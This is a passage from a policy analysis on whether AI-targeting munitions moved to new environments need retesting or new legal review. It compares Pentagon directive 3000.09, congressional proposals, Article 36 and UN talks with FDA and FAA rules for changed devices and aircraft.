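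It is also unclear who would monitor weapons under a command that Hegseth announced in September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants this command to begin operating by October 2027, with some of the powers of an armed service. The 2023 directive assigns the duty to monitor and retest to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. An updated directive would have to add the new command or make clear that the services keep the duty.

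### What Congress has proposed

Congress could write parts of the directive into law so that the Pentagon could no longer change them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a plan in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would codify the senior review and set testing criteria, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

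The repository could help officials notice if one weapon's mistakes were clustering in a particular region or season. They would also need to know how many opportunities the weapon had to make a mistake in that region or season. The targeting records could supply that number, but only if they included the objects the weapon examined and rejected.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. After an accident, these procedures would help establish who should have stopped the munition, but not whether it had needed a new test beforehand.

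The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Neither version appears to have become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House texts but no compromise with the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a related spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the Senate version by its bill number.

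### What Congress already receives

Three earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to report on the directive. Under the 2024 act, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers.

Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing such a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the estimated period, and they recommend closing this gap.

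Section 1061 has a similar gap for changes of environment. The notice does not have to include where the weapon will be used or what conditions its tests covered. Suppose the Deputy Secretary issued a waiver for the munition because of a summer war in Europe and estimated that the waiver would last two years. If the brigade moved to a jungle six months later, section 1061 would not require a new notice. The move might appear in the annual report, but possibly not until months after the first attacks.

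### How often do senior reviews happen?

The Pentagon has not published a count of senior reviews, approvals or refusals. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

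Outsiders therefore cannot tell how officials interpret "substantially". A low number of repeat reviews could mean that services rarely moved weapons beyond their approved scope, that the approvals were very broad, or that programme offices seldom judged a change to be substantial. To tell which is true, the committees would need to see the scope of each approval and a list of the places where troops later used the weapon.

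## Does a new environment call for a new legal review?

Engineers test whether a weapon works, and government lawyers decide whether their country's forces may lawfully use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires most countries to conduct this legal review. It covers new weapons but does not mention existing weapons used in a new environment. Lawyers can therefore argue either that using a weapon in snow requires no new review, or that a review based on summer tests never covered winter use.

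### What the lawyers decide

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers reviewing the weapon ask, among other things, whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. If not, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and commanders may not use it anywhere.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol. It reviews weapons under its own policies, and DoD Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the weapons it covers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether Article 36 binds countries outside the Protocol as customary law, and what states must review and when.

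Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A rifle is not unlawful just because someone could shoot a prisoner with it. Whether a new theatre calls for a new review therefore depends partly on the use the reviewers had in mind. A January campaign is still the expected use if the munition's file describes attacks on armoured vehicles in land warfare, but not if the file describes summer farmland. Launching one munition during a freak snowfall in May does not change the weapon's normal use, but sending a whole brigade north for the winter probably does.

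Reviewers of older automated weapons could usually take the setting for granted. Sari (2026) notes that forces have used systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun developed by the US Navy, mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A munition that searches farmland for tanks will often fly over civilians, and their number can change from week to week.

Article 36 also covers acquisition, so a sale can trigger a review even if a change of weather might not. Suppose Poland has reviewed the munition for its own summer fields. If Polish troops take it into deep snow, Article 36 does not clearly require anything more. But if Poland sells it to Finland, Finland has to review it before adopting it, because the weapon is new to Finland. Finnish lawyers would presumably ask how it performs in snow.

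### Should the commander deal with the new setting?

On one view, a weapon needs a new legal review only if it is modified. A new environment is then covered by targeting law, which requires commanders in each attack to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, take precautions, and call off the attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), divided the work in much this way. Under the draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Retraining a model would often meet that description, but using the same model over snow would not, however much its effects changed, because nobody has modified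 it.

This division makes practical sense. Armies do not ask for a new legal review whenever they move a gun from the desert to a town. The gunners' commander can see the houses and has to adjust. A commander also knows more than lawyers in the capital about who drives through a valley at night.

But unlike a gun, the munition may perform very differently in a new environment. A shell lands about as accurately in a town as in the desert, so the reviewers' findings about the gun remain true. Snow might triple the munition's false alarm rate, and a commander can't tell that by looking at a white field.

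The commander may also have very little time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software, and a legal officer who has thirty seconds to give advice. The article proposes a short script, in which the first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That question is sensible when software recommends a target to a person, but nobody sees the munition's target after launch, so the commander has to decide beforehand about whatever it might find in the next half hour.

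### Is reliability part of what the lawyers reviewed?

On the opposing view, the lawyers approved the munition because tests showed that it could tell tanks from tractors. If the test results don't show whether it can do so in snow, the approval doesn't cover its use there. A material change of environment would then require the review to be reopened, even if the weapon stayed the same.

Some legal scholars have gone part of the way towards this view. According to an article in The Cove, Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland have considered whether software that helps commanders choose targets needs another review in service when someone updates, retrains or replaces its model. The article urges the Australian Department of Defence to publish what would trigger such a review. It cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 as a warning that a supplier can change while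 the armed forces are still working out their rules.

The proposal addresses changes to a model, not its move to a new theatre. But the reason to review a retrained model is that it may make different mistakes, and an unchanged model may also do so in a new place. In the radar tests described earlier, a new scene cut the best network's accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, even though the network had not been modified.

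The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes requirements for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for adequate reliability as essential to meaningful human control, and says they help armed forces comply with the law. The paper does not call for a new review in each theatre. But if lawful use depends on reliability, an army that fights where nobody has measured the weapon's reliability has a legal problem as well as a technical one.

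A difficulty for this view is that no treaty specifies what share of a munition's flags must be correct. In the earlier example, that share fell from 83 to 31 percent as tanks became rarer, and reviewers would have no legal threshold for judging either figure. "Material" could also prove as hard to apply as "substantially" in the Pentagon's directive.

The same example suggests how to divide the work between lawyers and commanders. A commander who knows the munition's two error rates and has a rough count of vehicles can calculate that fall and decide not to launch, without a new review. But snow may make the known error rates wrong. The case for reopening the review is strongest when a change casts doubt on the measurements the lawyers relied on. New traffic could also do that if it included types of vehicle the model had not encountered.

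A reopened review could also be narrow. Snow does not change the warhead, so the lawyers could keep their earlier finding on unnecessary suffering. They would need to reconsider only whether troops can still direct the munition at military targets, and under what restrictions.

### Australian and British policy

In its March 2026 AI policy, Australia's Department of Defence accepts that Article 36 requires legal reviews of "all new weapons, means and methods of warfare". An article in The Cove interprets this as a commitment to review at acquisition, and argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet give commanders a standard for acting on targets that AI recommends.

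The United Kingdom, which is also bound by Article 36, set out rules for military AI in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The Cove cites version 1.1 of JSP 936, from November 2024, for the standard of "appropriate human oversight". Wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

These British phrases tie the degree of supervision to the context, whereas the Australian wording ties the legal review to the novelty of the weapon. A British commander in unexpected snow could reasonably conclude that the new context requires an operator to confirm every target. That might prevent many mistakes if the operator had a clear picture and enough time. But neither army can determine from the phrases alone whether a legal review completed in July still holds in January.

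The Cove also proposes that staff flag a recommended target if the software's training data are doubtful, if an ally supplied the recommendation or if someone has recently updated the model. The flag would require extra records and could lead to a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. An army could easily add a flag for use outside the tested conditions. For the munition, staff would have to raise that flag while planning the mission, when a commander could still choose another weapon.

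### Limits in the United Nations draft

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's December 2025 draft would have had states ensure that commanders can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. One way is to limit the weapon's types of target, how long and where it operates, and the number of engagements. For the munition, these limits might be six types of armoured vehicle, thirty minutes, a rectangle on the map and one attack.

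All four limits could stay the same while the environment changed completely. A limit on where a weapon may fly still helps, because a smaller area contains fewer tractors to hit by mistake and is easier to check for civilians. But it doesn't restrict the conditions in which the weapon may fly, and the same area contains wheat in July and snow in January.

A separate paragraph of the draft deals with the environment more directly by prohibiting the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". An army that launched the munition over snow without any winter tests would find it hard to show that it could anticipate the effects. This rule could therefore make the army test again before an attack, even without a new legal review.

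The two provisions also differ in force. The draft prohibits attacks with unpredictable effects, but says only that states "should" review modifications, test weapons and limit their use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to this in March 2026. *Box IV* (2026), its statement on the part of the draft on reviews and testing, calls for a legally binding text.

At a consultation in January, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. By July the draft again contained such requirements, and the ICRC urged states to keep them. It also wanted the group to restore language limiting targets to those that are military by nature, similar to the limit Bruun and Bo suggest.

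### What did the review conference decide?

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The earlier drafts may therefore differ from the agreed wording on reviews and reliability. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the meeting that the agreed measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects "in different circumstances".

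The report also changes the December draft's description of an autonomous weapon from a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components to a combination "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that the new phrase could cover a loose network in which the sensor that finds a target, the software that checks it and the weapon that strikes it vary with the circumstances. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review.

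This could matter when an army moves a munition to a new theatre. Suppose the munition receives its search area from one kind of reconnaissance drone in Poland and from an ally's satellites in the Philippines. If the satellites and the munition count as a new combination, a lawyer could argue that the army has adopted a new weapon, even though the munition is the same. Sari considers it unclear whether the group intended such a wide scope.

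Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. On 21 November, the CCW's review conference in Geneva gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, but it did not authorise treaty negotiations and put off deciding whether the instrument should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a treaty mandate, which needed consensus among 128 states. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

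The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia had also told the September meeting that states should choose their own methods of human control. Any state could decide on its own that a new environment requires a new legal review. For this to become an international rule, the expert group would have to extend the duty to review modifications so that it also covers changes in the conditions of use, and Russia and the United States could block that.

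## How do medical-device regulators decide which changes need new evidence?

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the law on weapons reviews defines how large a change must be before officials review a weapon again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses equally vague terms for medical devices, but it has published a procedure for interpreting them. It can also approve some changes to an AI model in advance. An army could borrow both ideas for a targeting model, but they work less well when the model stays the same and the conditions change.

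### The rule for a changed device

Many American devices reach the market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in intended use, the purpose for which it sells the device. For devices that need premarket approval, generally those with the highest risks, a stricter rule covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

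The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret the words "major" and "significant" differently. The agency first published guidance on these words in 1997. The guidance is not binding, although the regulation it interprets is.

The word "could" makes the rule strict, because a manufacturer must submit any change that a risk assessment finds could have a significant effect, even if every test goes well. This includes improvements as well as harms. Suppose the munition's developer retrained the model to find tanks in snow. Under a rule like the FDA's, the developer would need new approval because the retraining was meant to make a large difference. Good winter results would support the application, but the developer would still have to apply.

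The manufacturer initially decides whether a change needs a submission. It must keep a record of the change and show that record to FDA investigators on request. If the change needs a submission, the manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

### Four questions about a software change

The FDA's procedure for software is a flowchart with four questions. The manufacturer first asks whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. If so, the manufacturer usually just records the change.

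Next, the manufacturer asks whether the change only returns the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, laboratory software reads the specimen number 12345%678 as 12345, so a result could end up in the wrong patient's file. The specification already defined how to handle such characters, so the correction only makes the software comply and needs no new clearance.

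Retraining a targeting model would be hard to classify as this kind of repair. The munition's contract requires 90 percent recall, and retraining might restore recall to that level after a bad update. But the new parameters could also change which tractors the model mistakes for tanks.

The third question concerns harm and has two parts. The manufacturer first checks whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the device's existing safeguards do not control. Serious harm means an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment or death. If a manufacturer adds a measurement to a brain monitor, an error in the calculation could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, so the change needs a new 510(k). Removing a measurement that doctors do not use creates no such risk. The manufacturer then checks whether the change requires a new or altered safeguard to prevent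 serious harm.

Finally, the manufacturer asks whether the change could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job, including its speed, reliability and operating limits. If the answer is again no, the manufacturer records its reasons and goes ahead with the change.

Three of the principles behind the flowchart matter for weapons. First, the manufacturer compares each new version of a device with the version the FDA last cleared, not the version immediately before it. Suppose the army approves a munition whose model has 92 percent recall, and the developer then updates the model five times, lowering recall by two points each time. Each version differs little from the one before, but the fifth has only 82 percent recall. Under the Pentagon's directive, officials likewise compare a modified weapon with what they previously approved.

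Under another principle, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm should judge the risk by severity alone. This matters for software because its failures tend to be systematic, so the FDA considers traditional statistics unable to predict how often they will occur. Judging a weapon by severity alone would make almost any new kind of mistake serious enough to review. An army can estimate how often a trained model errs in conditions it has tested by counting the errors there, but if it has never tested the model over snow, it can judge the risk there only by severity.

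Under the guidance, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may also need new clearance, even if the manufacturer claims the same performance and risks. The directive does not specify whether new parameters count as a changed algorithm. By the FDA's reasoning, an army would be wise to assume that they do, because two versions of a model can both find 92 percent of tanks but miss different ones.

### How does a change control plan work?

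Developers of AI devices often retrain their models, and under the ordinary rule each significant retraining would need its own submission. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative by adding section 515C to the federal law on medical devices. A manufacturer can now submit a change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

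The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance from December 2024, explains that a plan should contain three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 reissue keeps all three.

In the description, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states whether software or people will implement each change, how often updates will come, and whether every device will receive the same version. A manufacturer that wants to adapt a model to a particular hospital has to explain which local conditions would justify that.

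The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four parts.

- **Data.** The manufacturer describes how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. If the manufacturer plans to use the same test data more than once, it needs a way to stop developers from learning too much from earlier results.
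- **Retraining.** The plan identifies the parts of the model that may change and the events that will prompt retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data, a date or an observed drift in the data.
- **Performance.** The manufacturer chooses its measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- **Updates.** The manufacturer explains how it will install the new version, tell users about any difference in performance, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

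If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may retest if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An army that copied this exception would have to monitor its use closely, because a developer under wartime pressure could blame each failure on an unrelated cause, such as the weather, and retest until the model passed.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The same assessment would make sense for a munition due to receive both a winter model and a new camera, because losses measured separately can mislead, as Shaya's radar experiments suggested.

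A manufacturer will probably need a new submission before making a significant change outside the plan, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize devices that depart from it. Rewriting the plan generally needs a new submission too, because a manufacturer could otherwise lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

### A skin-lesion camera

The 2024 guidance illustrates these rules with hypothetical devices, including software that analyses pictures of skin lesions to help a family doctor with a diagnosis. The manufacturer validated it with a single camera and now wants it to run on smartphones and tablets. Its plan specifies the minimum quality of the new cameras, the test method and the performance the software must reach.

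Two new smartphones meet the camera specification, and the software performs as well on them as before, by the statistical test in the protocol. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without asking the FDA. It would need a new submission to add a thermal camera, because the plan does not mention thermal cameras. It would also need one to sell a version directly to patients, because the plan does not address the risks of patients using the software without a doctor.

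An army could write a similar plan for replacing the munition's camera. It might allow any daylight camera whose pixels each cover ten centimetres of ground or less, if the model passes a fixed test with it. A coarser camera or a thermal one would require a new decision. This would fill the gap the Pentagon's directive leaves on new sensors.

Another hypothetical case concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains its model for a group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard, the method for establishing the correct answer in each case. It needs a new submission because it did not carry out the change as the plan required.

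In war, an army is likely to depart from its planned test method. Suppose the plan requires tests against vehicles whose positions surveyors have recorded, but testers at the front have only drone footage labelled by tired analysts. If an analyst and the model both overlook a tank under netting, the test would not count the model's miss, and its recall would appear better than it is. A strict rule would prevent the army from treating the two tests as equivalent, but it would also delay the update.

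### Which changes can nobody approve in advance?

A plan may cover a group of patients within the population for which the FDA authorised the device. For example, a manufacturer that had too little data on children could plan to retrain when it has more. But the change must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its indications for use, which describe the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA considers most changes to the indications too hard to judge beforehand.

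The guidance includes an example similar to a change of theatre. A manufacturer of a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging wants to release a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population. The manufacturer's plan covers only faster detection, so the release needs a new submission.

Whether a change needs a new decision therefore depends largely on how officials word the original approval. If they approve the munition for open cropland year-round but have only summer data, a plan could cover retraining and testing for winter. If they approve it for summer only, the same retraining would extend the approved use and need a new decision. Under a very broad approval, a developer could treat almost any theatre as a planned variation on one use, so the plan would offer little protection.

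### When the hospital changes and the device does not

The 510(k) rule applies to a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified". The manufacturer makes the change, so it can notice, record and report it. It has no such change to report when a hospital's patients get older, a clinic buys a new scanner or doctors start ordering a test for healthier people. The software has not changed, and the rule does not require a new submission as long as the intended use also stays the same.

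In the oesophagus contest described earlier, the best team's flags became far less reliable once growths were as rare as in routine check-ups, even though no one had changed the software. A hospital that moved such a product from a specialist clinic to routine check-ups would send far more healthy patients for further examination per growth found. The move might count as a change in the product's use if the labelling specified which patients it was for, but the hospital would be making the change, and the 510(k) rule is addressed to manufacturers.

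Change control plans narrow this gap a little. A manufacturer may name drift in the data as a reason to retrain, and the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make planned changes. But the plans are voluntary, and they treat drift as a reason to improve the model, while a hospital also needs to know whether to keep using the old one in the meantime. Aviation regulators address this problem more directly when they ask whether the assumptions behind an aircraft's original certification still hold.

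On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real World Evaluation of AI Enabled* (2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists factors that can worsen performance, including user behaviour, new clinical guidelines, and changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, input data and hospital infrastructure. The agency notes that manufacturers and others test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

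The agency's questions included what "triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation" and how to define a decline in performance. The request proposed no policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025. The regulator with the most developed rules on changed devices was still asking hospitals and manufacturers for ideas, so armed forces will not find a ready-made trigger for revalidation in its request.

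### What are regulators doing about drift in 2026?

The agency has since started to collect evidence. In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), more than 1,600 such devices have FDA authorisation, and regulators have had no central way to track them after hospitals install them. ECRI will form a group of hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of data and post the results on public dashboards. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the first results will take some time.

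Until then, public evidence on how often devices fail in new hospitals will remain patchy. Yesil, a doctor who also runs a health AI company, writes that hospital algorithms frequently fail on patients unlike those in their training data, but gives no rates. The enlarged-heart model described earlier missed most cases in its worst group of patients, so at a hospital that treated many such patients, it would perform well below its average score. But that study compared groups of patients and did not follow a device from one hospital to another.

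Before a hospital relies on a model, it can test the software on its own recent cases without waiting for national figures. It can keep the output from the doctors and compare it with the diagnoses they eventually reached. It can repeat the test when its scanners or patients change. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

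An army should settle the same two matters before it ships a munition to a new theatre. The second is easier because a commander can name an officer with authority to suspend the weapon, and if it starts to snow, that officer can do so without statistics.

The FDA may issue new rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after sale among other topics (FDA, 2026). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

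### What carries over to weapons?

The idea of intended use applies well to weapons. A manufacturer has to tell the FDA what its device is for and which patients it is meant for, and officials can compare any later change with that statement, called the indications for use. The Pentagon's directive does not require an approval to list the tested conditions, but the Pentagon could adopt the same format and have each approval list the vehicles, seasons, terrain and level of civilian traffic covered by testing.

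Advance protocols also carry over to weapons, and they could save time during a campaign. Paragraph 3.c of the directive requires new tests after a model changes, and testers will lose weeks if they start arguing about pass marks mid-campaign. Suppose the army had agreed before the war that a winter model must find at least 88 percent of tanks in snow, with false alarms no higher than 2 percent, and must also repeat the summer test. The testers would still have to fly over snow, but they would know what to measure, and nobody could relax the standard to satisfy an impatient brigade.

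Because a developer can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other, such a standard needs a limit on each. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, and its plan allows sensitivity (the medical term for recall) to fall by no more than a fixed margin.

The FDA also wants test data to represent a device's intended patients by age, sex, race, severity of disease and other characteristics. For a weapon, the groups would include types of civilian vehicle, regions, and people of different ages and styles of dress. An army can ask for results by group as easily as a regulator can. But the heart study showed that the obvious groups may not be enough.

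The FDA also relies on monitoring after release, which depends on conditions that an army does not have. Hospitals learn about many errors because patients come back. If software overlooks a tumour, a later scan or biopsy may reveal it, and the hospital can check the original image. This feedback is slow and incomplete, since some patients go elsewhere and many healthy ones never have the test that would confirm they are healthy, but it is far better than the brigade's. The brigade rarely learns of a tank that the munition missed and may be unable to inspect a burning vehicle in enemy territory. To rely on monitoring as the FDA does, an army would have to pay for independent sightings.

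Medical software also rarely faces an opponent trying to deceive it. A disease may change, but not in order to evade the software. The FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of their planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, so that users know what to expect. If an army published the same details, enemy crews would learn which kinds of camouflage its testers had left out. The army could give the full plan to its commanders and to legislators with security clearance, but outside researchers could not check it.

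A hospital can usually switch off a model it doubts and let doctors read the scans as they did before. A brigade under attack may have nothing else that can stop a column of tanks. Suspending the munition then also leads to deaths, so a commander could reasonably accept a higher error rate than a hospital would. This is a reason to set wartime pass marks separately instead of copying medical ones. It is a weaker reason to skip the test, because the commander can't judge whether an error rate is acceptable if nobody has measured it.

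The rules for medical devices and weapons differ most in who enforces them. A device manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change is significant, much as an armed service does under the directive. But the manufacturer knows that an outside agency can inspect its records, refuse clearance and go to court. The service that owns a munition answers to officials in its own department, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if the need is urgent. The nearest equivalent to an outside regulator is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the services but still part of the Pentagon. A change control plan would give the Director's office a fixed standard to hold the service to, though others would still decide whether to field the weapon.

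## How does aviation decide when a changed aircraft must be certified again?

Medical device rules mostly start from a change the manufacturer makes, so they can miss a device that stays the same while its surroundings change. Aviation regulators come closer to covering this case because they approve an aircraft together with the conditions in which crews may fly it. Flying it in other conditions first requires a changed approval, even if the aircraft itself stays the same.

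### A certificate with limits attached

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown through tests and other evidence that a design meets the airworthiness standards. Those tests then cover every aircraft built to that design. The certificate also covers operating limitations, including the maximum weight, the range of speeds and altitudes, the minimum crew, and the kinds of operation allowed, such as flight at night, in cloud or in icing conditions. The flight manual lists these limits, and crews must follow them by law.

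Ice changes the shape of a wing and adds weight. A light aircraft that nobody has tested in ice might cope with a thin layer, but its pilot is not allowed to fly into known icing until the manufacturer has tested the aircraft in ice and the FAA has approved the change. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, may allow forces to use a munition in winter conditions it has not been tested in, unless someone forbids it.

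### From minor changes to a new certificate

Section 21.93 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. By this standard, repainting the munition's casing would be a minor change. Retraining its targeting model would be a major one, because the weapon may then attack different objects.

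Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition of the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet. The FAA keeps tightening its standards, and manufacturers often prefer to modify an old design rather than certify a new one. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) justified the rule by citing a trend towards fewer new designs and more repeatedly changed ones.

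By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for it. The current rule, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2026), allows older standards in three cases: for a change that the FAA finds not significant, for areas the change does not affect, and where meeting the newer standard would be impractical or would not materially improve safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if "the assumptions used for certification" are no longer valid. The FAA also considers earlier design changes, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by dividing a large change into small ones.

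Even when a change is not significant, the manufacturer must still test the affected areas and show that they comply, though perhaps with an older standard. Suppose the army approved the munition when the limit on false alarms was 3 percent, then lowered the limit to 1 percent after an accident. If the army followed the FAA's approach, the munition would stay under the old limit after a minor repair, but after a significant change its targeting model would have to meet the new one.

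Section 21.19 sets the highest threshold. A manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". Redesigning a four-engine airliner to use two engines would be an example. The section does not list changes in operating environment, and a new theatre would not normally invalidate all the evidence for a munition anyway. Snow might invalidate every recognition test, but many tests of the warhead and fuze would still count.

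### Which assumptions have to remain valid?

The criterion of invalid assumptions is the part of these rules closest to revalidation and the hardest to interpret. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), defines the assumptions as the evaluations and decisions that led to the original approval. They can concern an aircraft's role or mission, flight envelope, limitations and pilot training. Moving operations from land to water would invalidate them, and so would expanding the flight envelope beyond the approved design parameters.

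The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an advisory body, reported in its *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) that officials and manufacturers have found this definition difficult to apply consistently outside the guidance's own examples. It also mentioned a perception that people use the criterion as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. The committee proposes to define the assumptions as the operating conditions, environments, intended uses and other features under which the manufacturer demonstrated compliance, a definition close to that of an operating envelope.

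Under the proposal, the assumptions fail when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the manufacturer can't reuse its original methods of testing and analysis (the "compliance approach"). Possible examples are flight in icing, a smaller minimum crew and a switch from a pilot to autonomous operation. These are recommendations, and the regulation still had its old wording in August 2026.

### Taking the munition into the snow

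Suppose the army approved the munition for use on open cropland from May to September and now wants to use it in deep snow in January. Under the 2016 guidance, the assumptions behind that approval no longer hold, because the new conditions are outside the approved envelope even though the munition's role is the same.

The answer is less certain under the committee's wording. Snow is a new environment for the munition, much as icing is for an aircraft. But the army could test the munition in snow as it did over wheat, by flying it over tanks and tractors in known positions and counting its errors. The army would get new results from the same method, so an official could reasonably decide that the change was not significant.

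In aviation, that decision would do limited harm, because the manufacturer would still have to show that the affected areas comply. But an army that used the committee's criterion as its only trigger for retesting could send the munition into snow without testing it there. It would do better to ask whether the old results still predict how the munition will perform. For snow, the radar and camera experiments described earlier give no reason to assume that they do.

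The committee's criterion works better when the meaning of an object changes. In the earlier example, the people driving pickup trucks after dark are mostly fighters in one valley and mostly farmers in the next. The old tests measured whether the model could find pickups, and it still can in the second valley. To learn how many attacks would hit farmers, testers would need another method, such as a survey of who drives there. The original approach no longer works, so the assumptions clearly fail, even though the model and the type of target are the same.

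Regulators and the committee have also disagreed about extrapolation. An international working group of aviation authorities objected to an earlier draft because it seemed to let manufacturers extend existing data to a changed aircraft and so avoid a finding that the change was significant. The committee replied that it had meant test methods rather than data, and dropped the word "extrapolated". The authorities' worry is well founded for a targeting model. Engineers can often calculate how an aircraft will behave slightly beyond a tested speed, but Shaya's radar networks lost very different amounts of accuracy over equal steps in viewing angle.

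The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee also proposes treating a change in the environment where an aircraft can operate as a functional change to the aircraft, and it notes that functional changes can occur without physical ones. Applied to weapons, this proposal would settle whether an unmodified weapon in a new environment counts as changed, which the Pentagon's directive leaves open. A munition that the army newly allows over snow would be a changed product, even though its hardware and software are the same.

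### The Boeing 737 MAX

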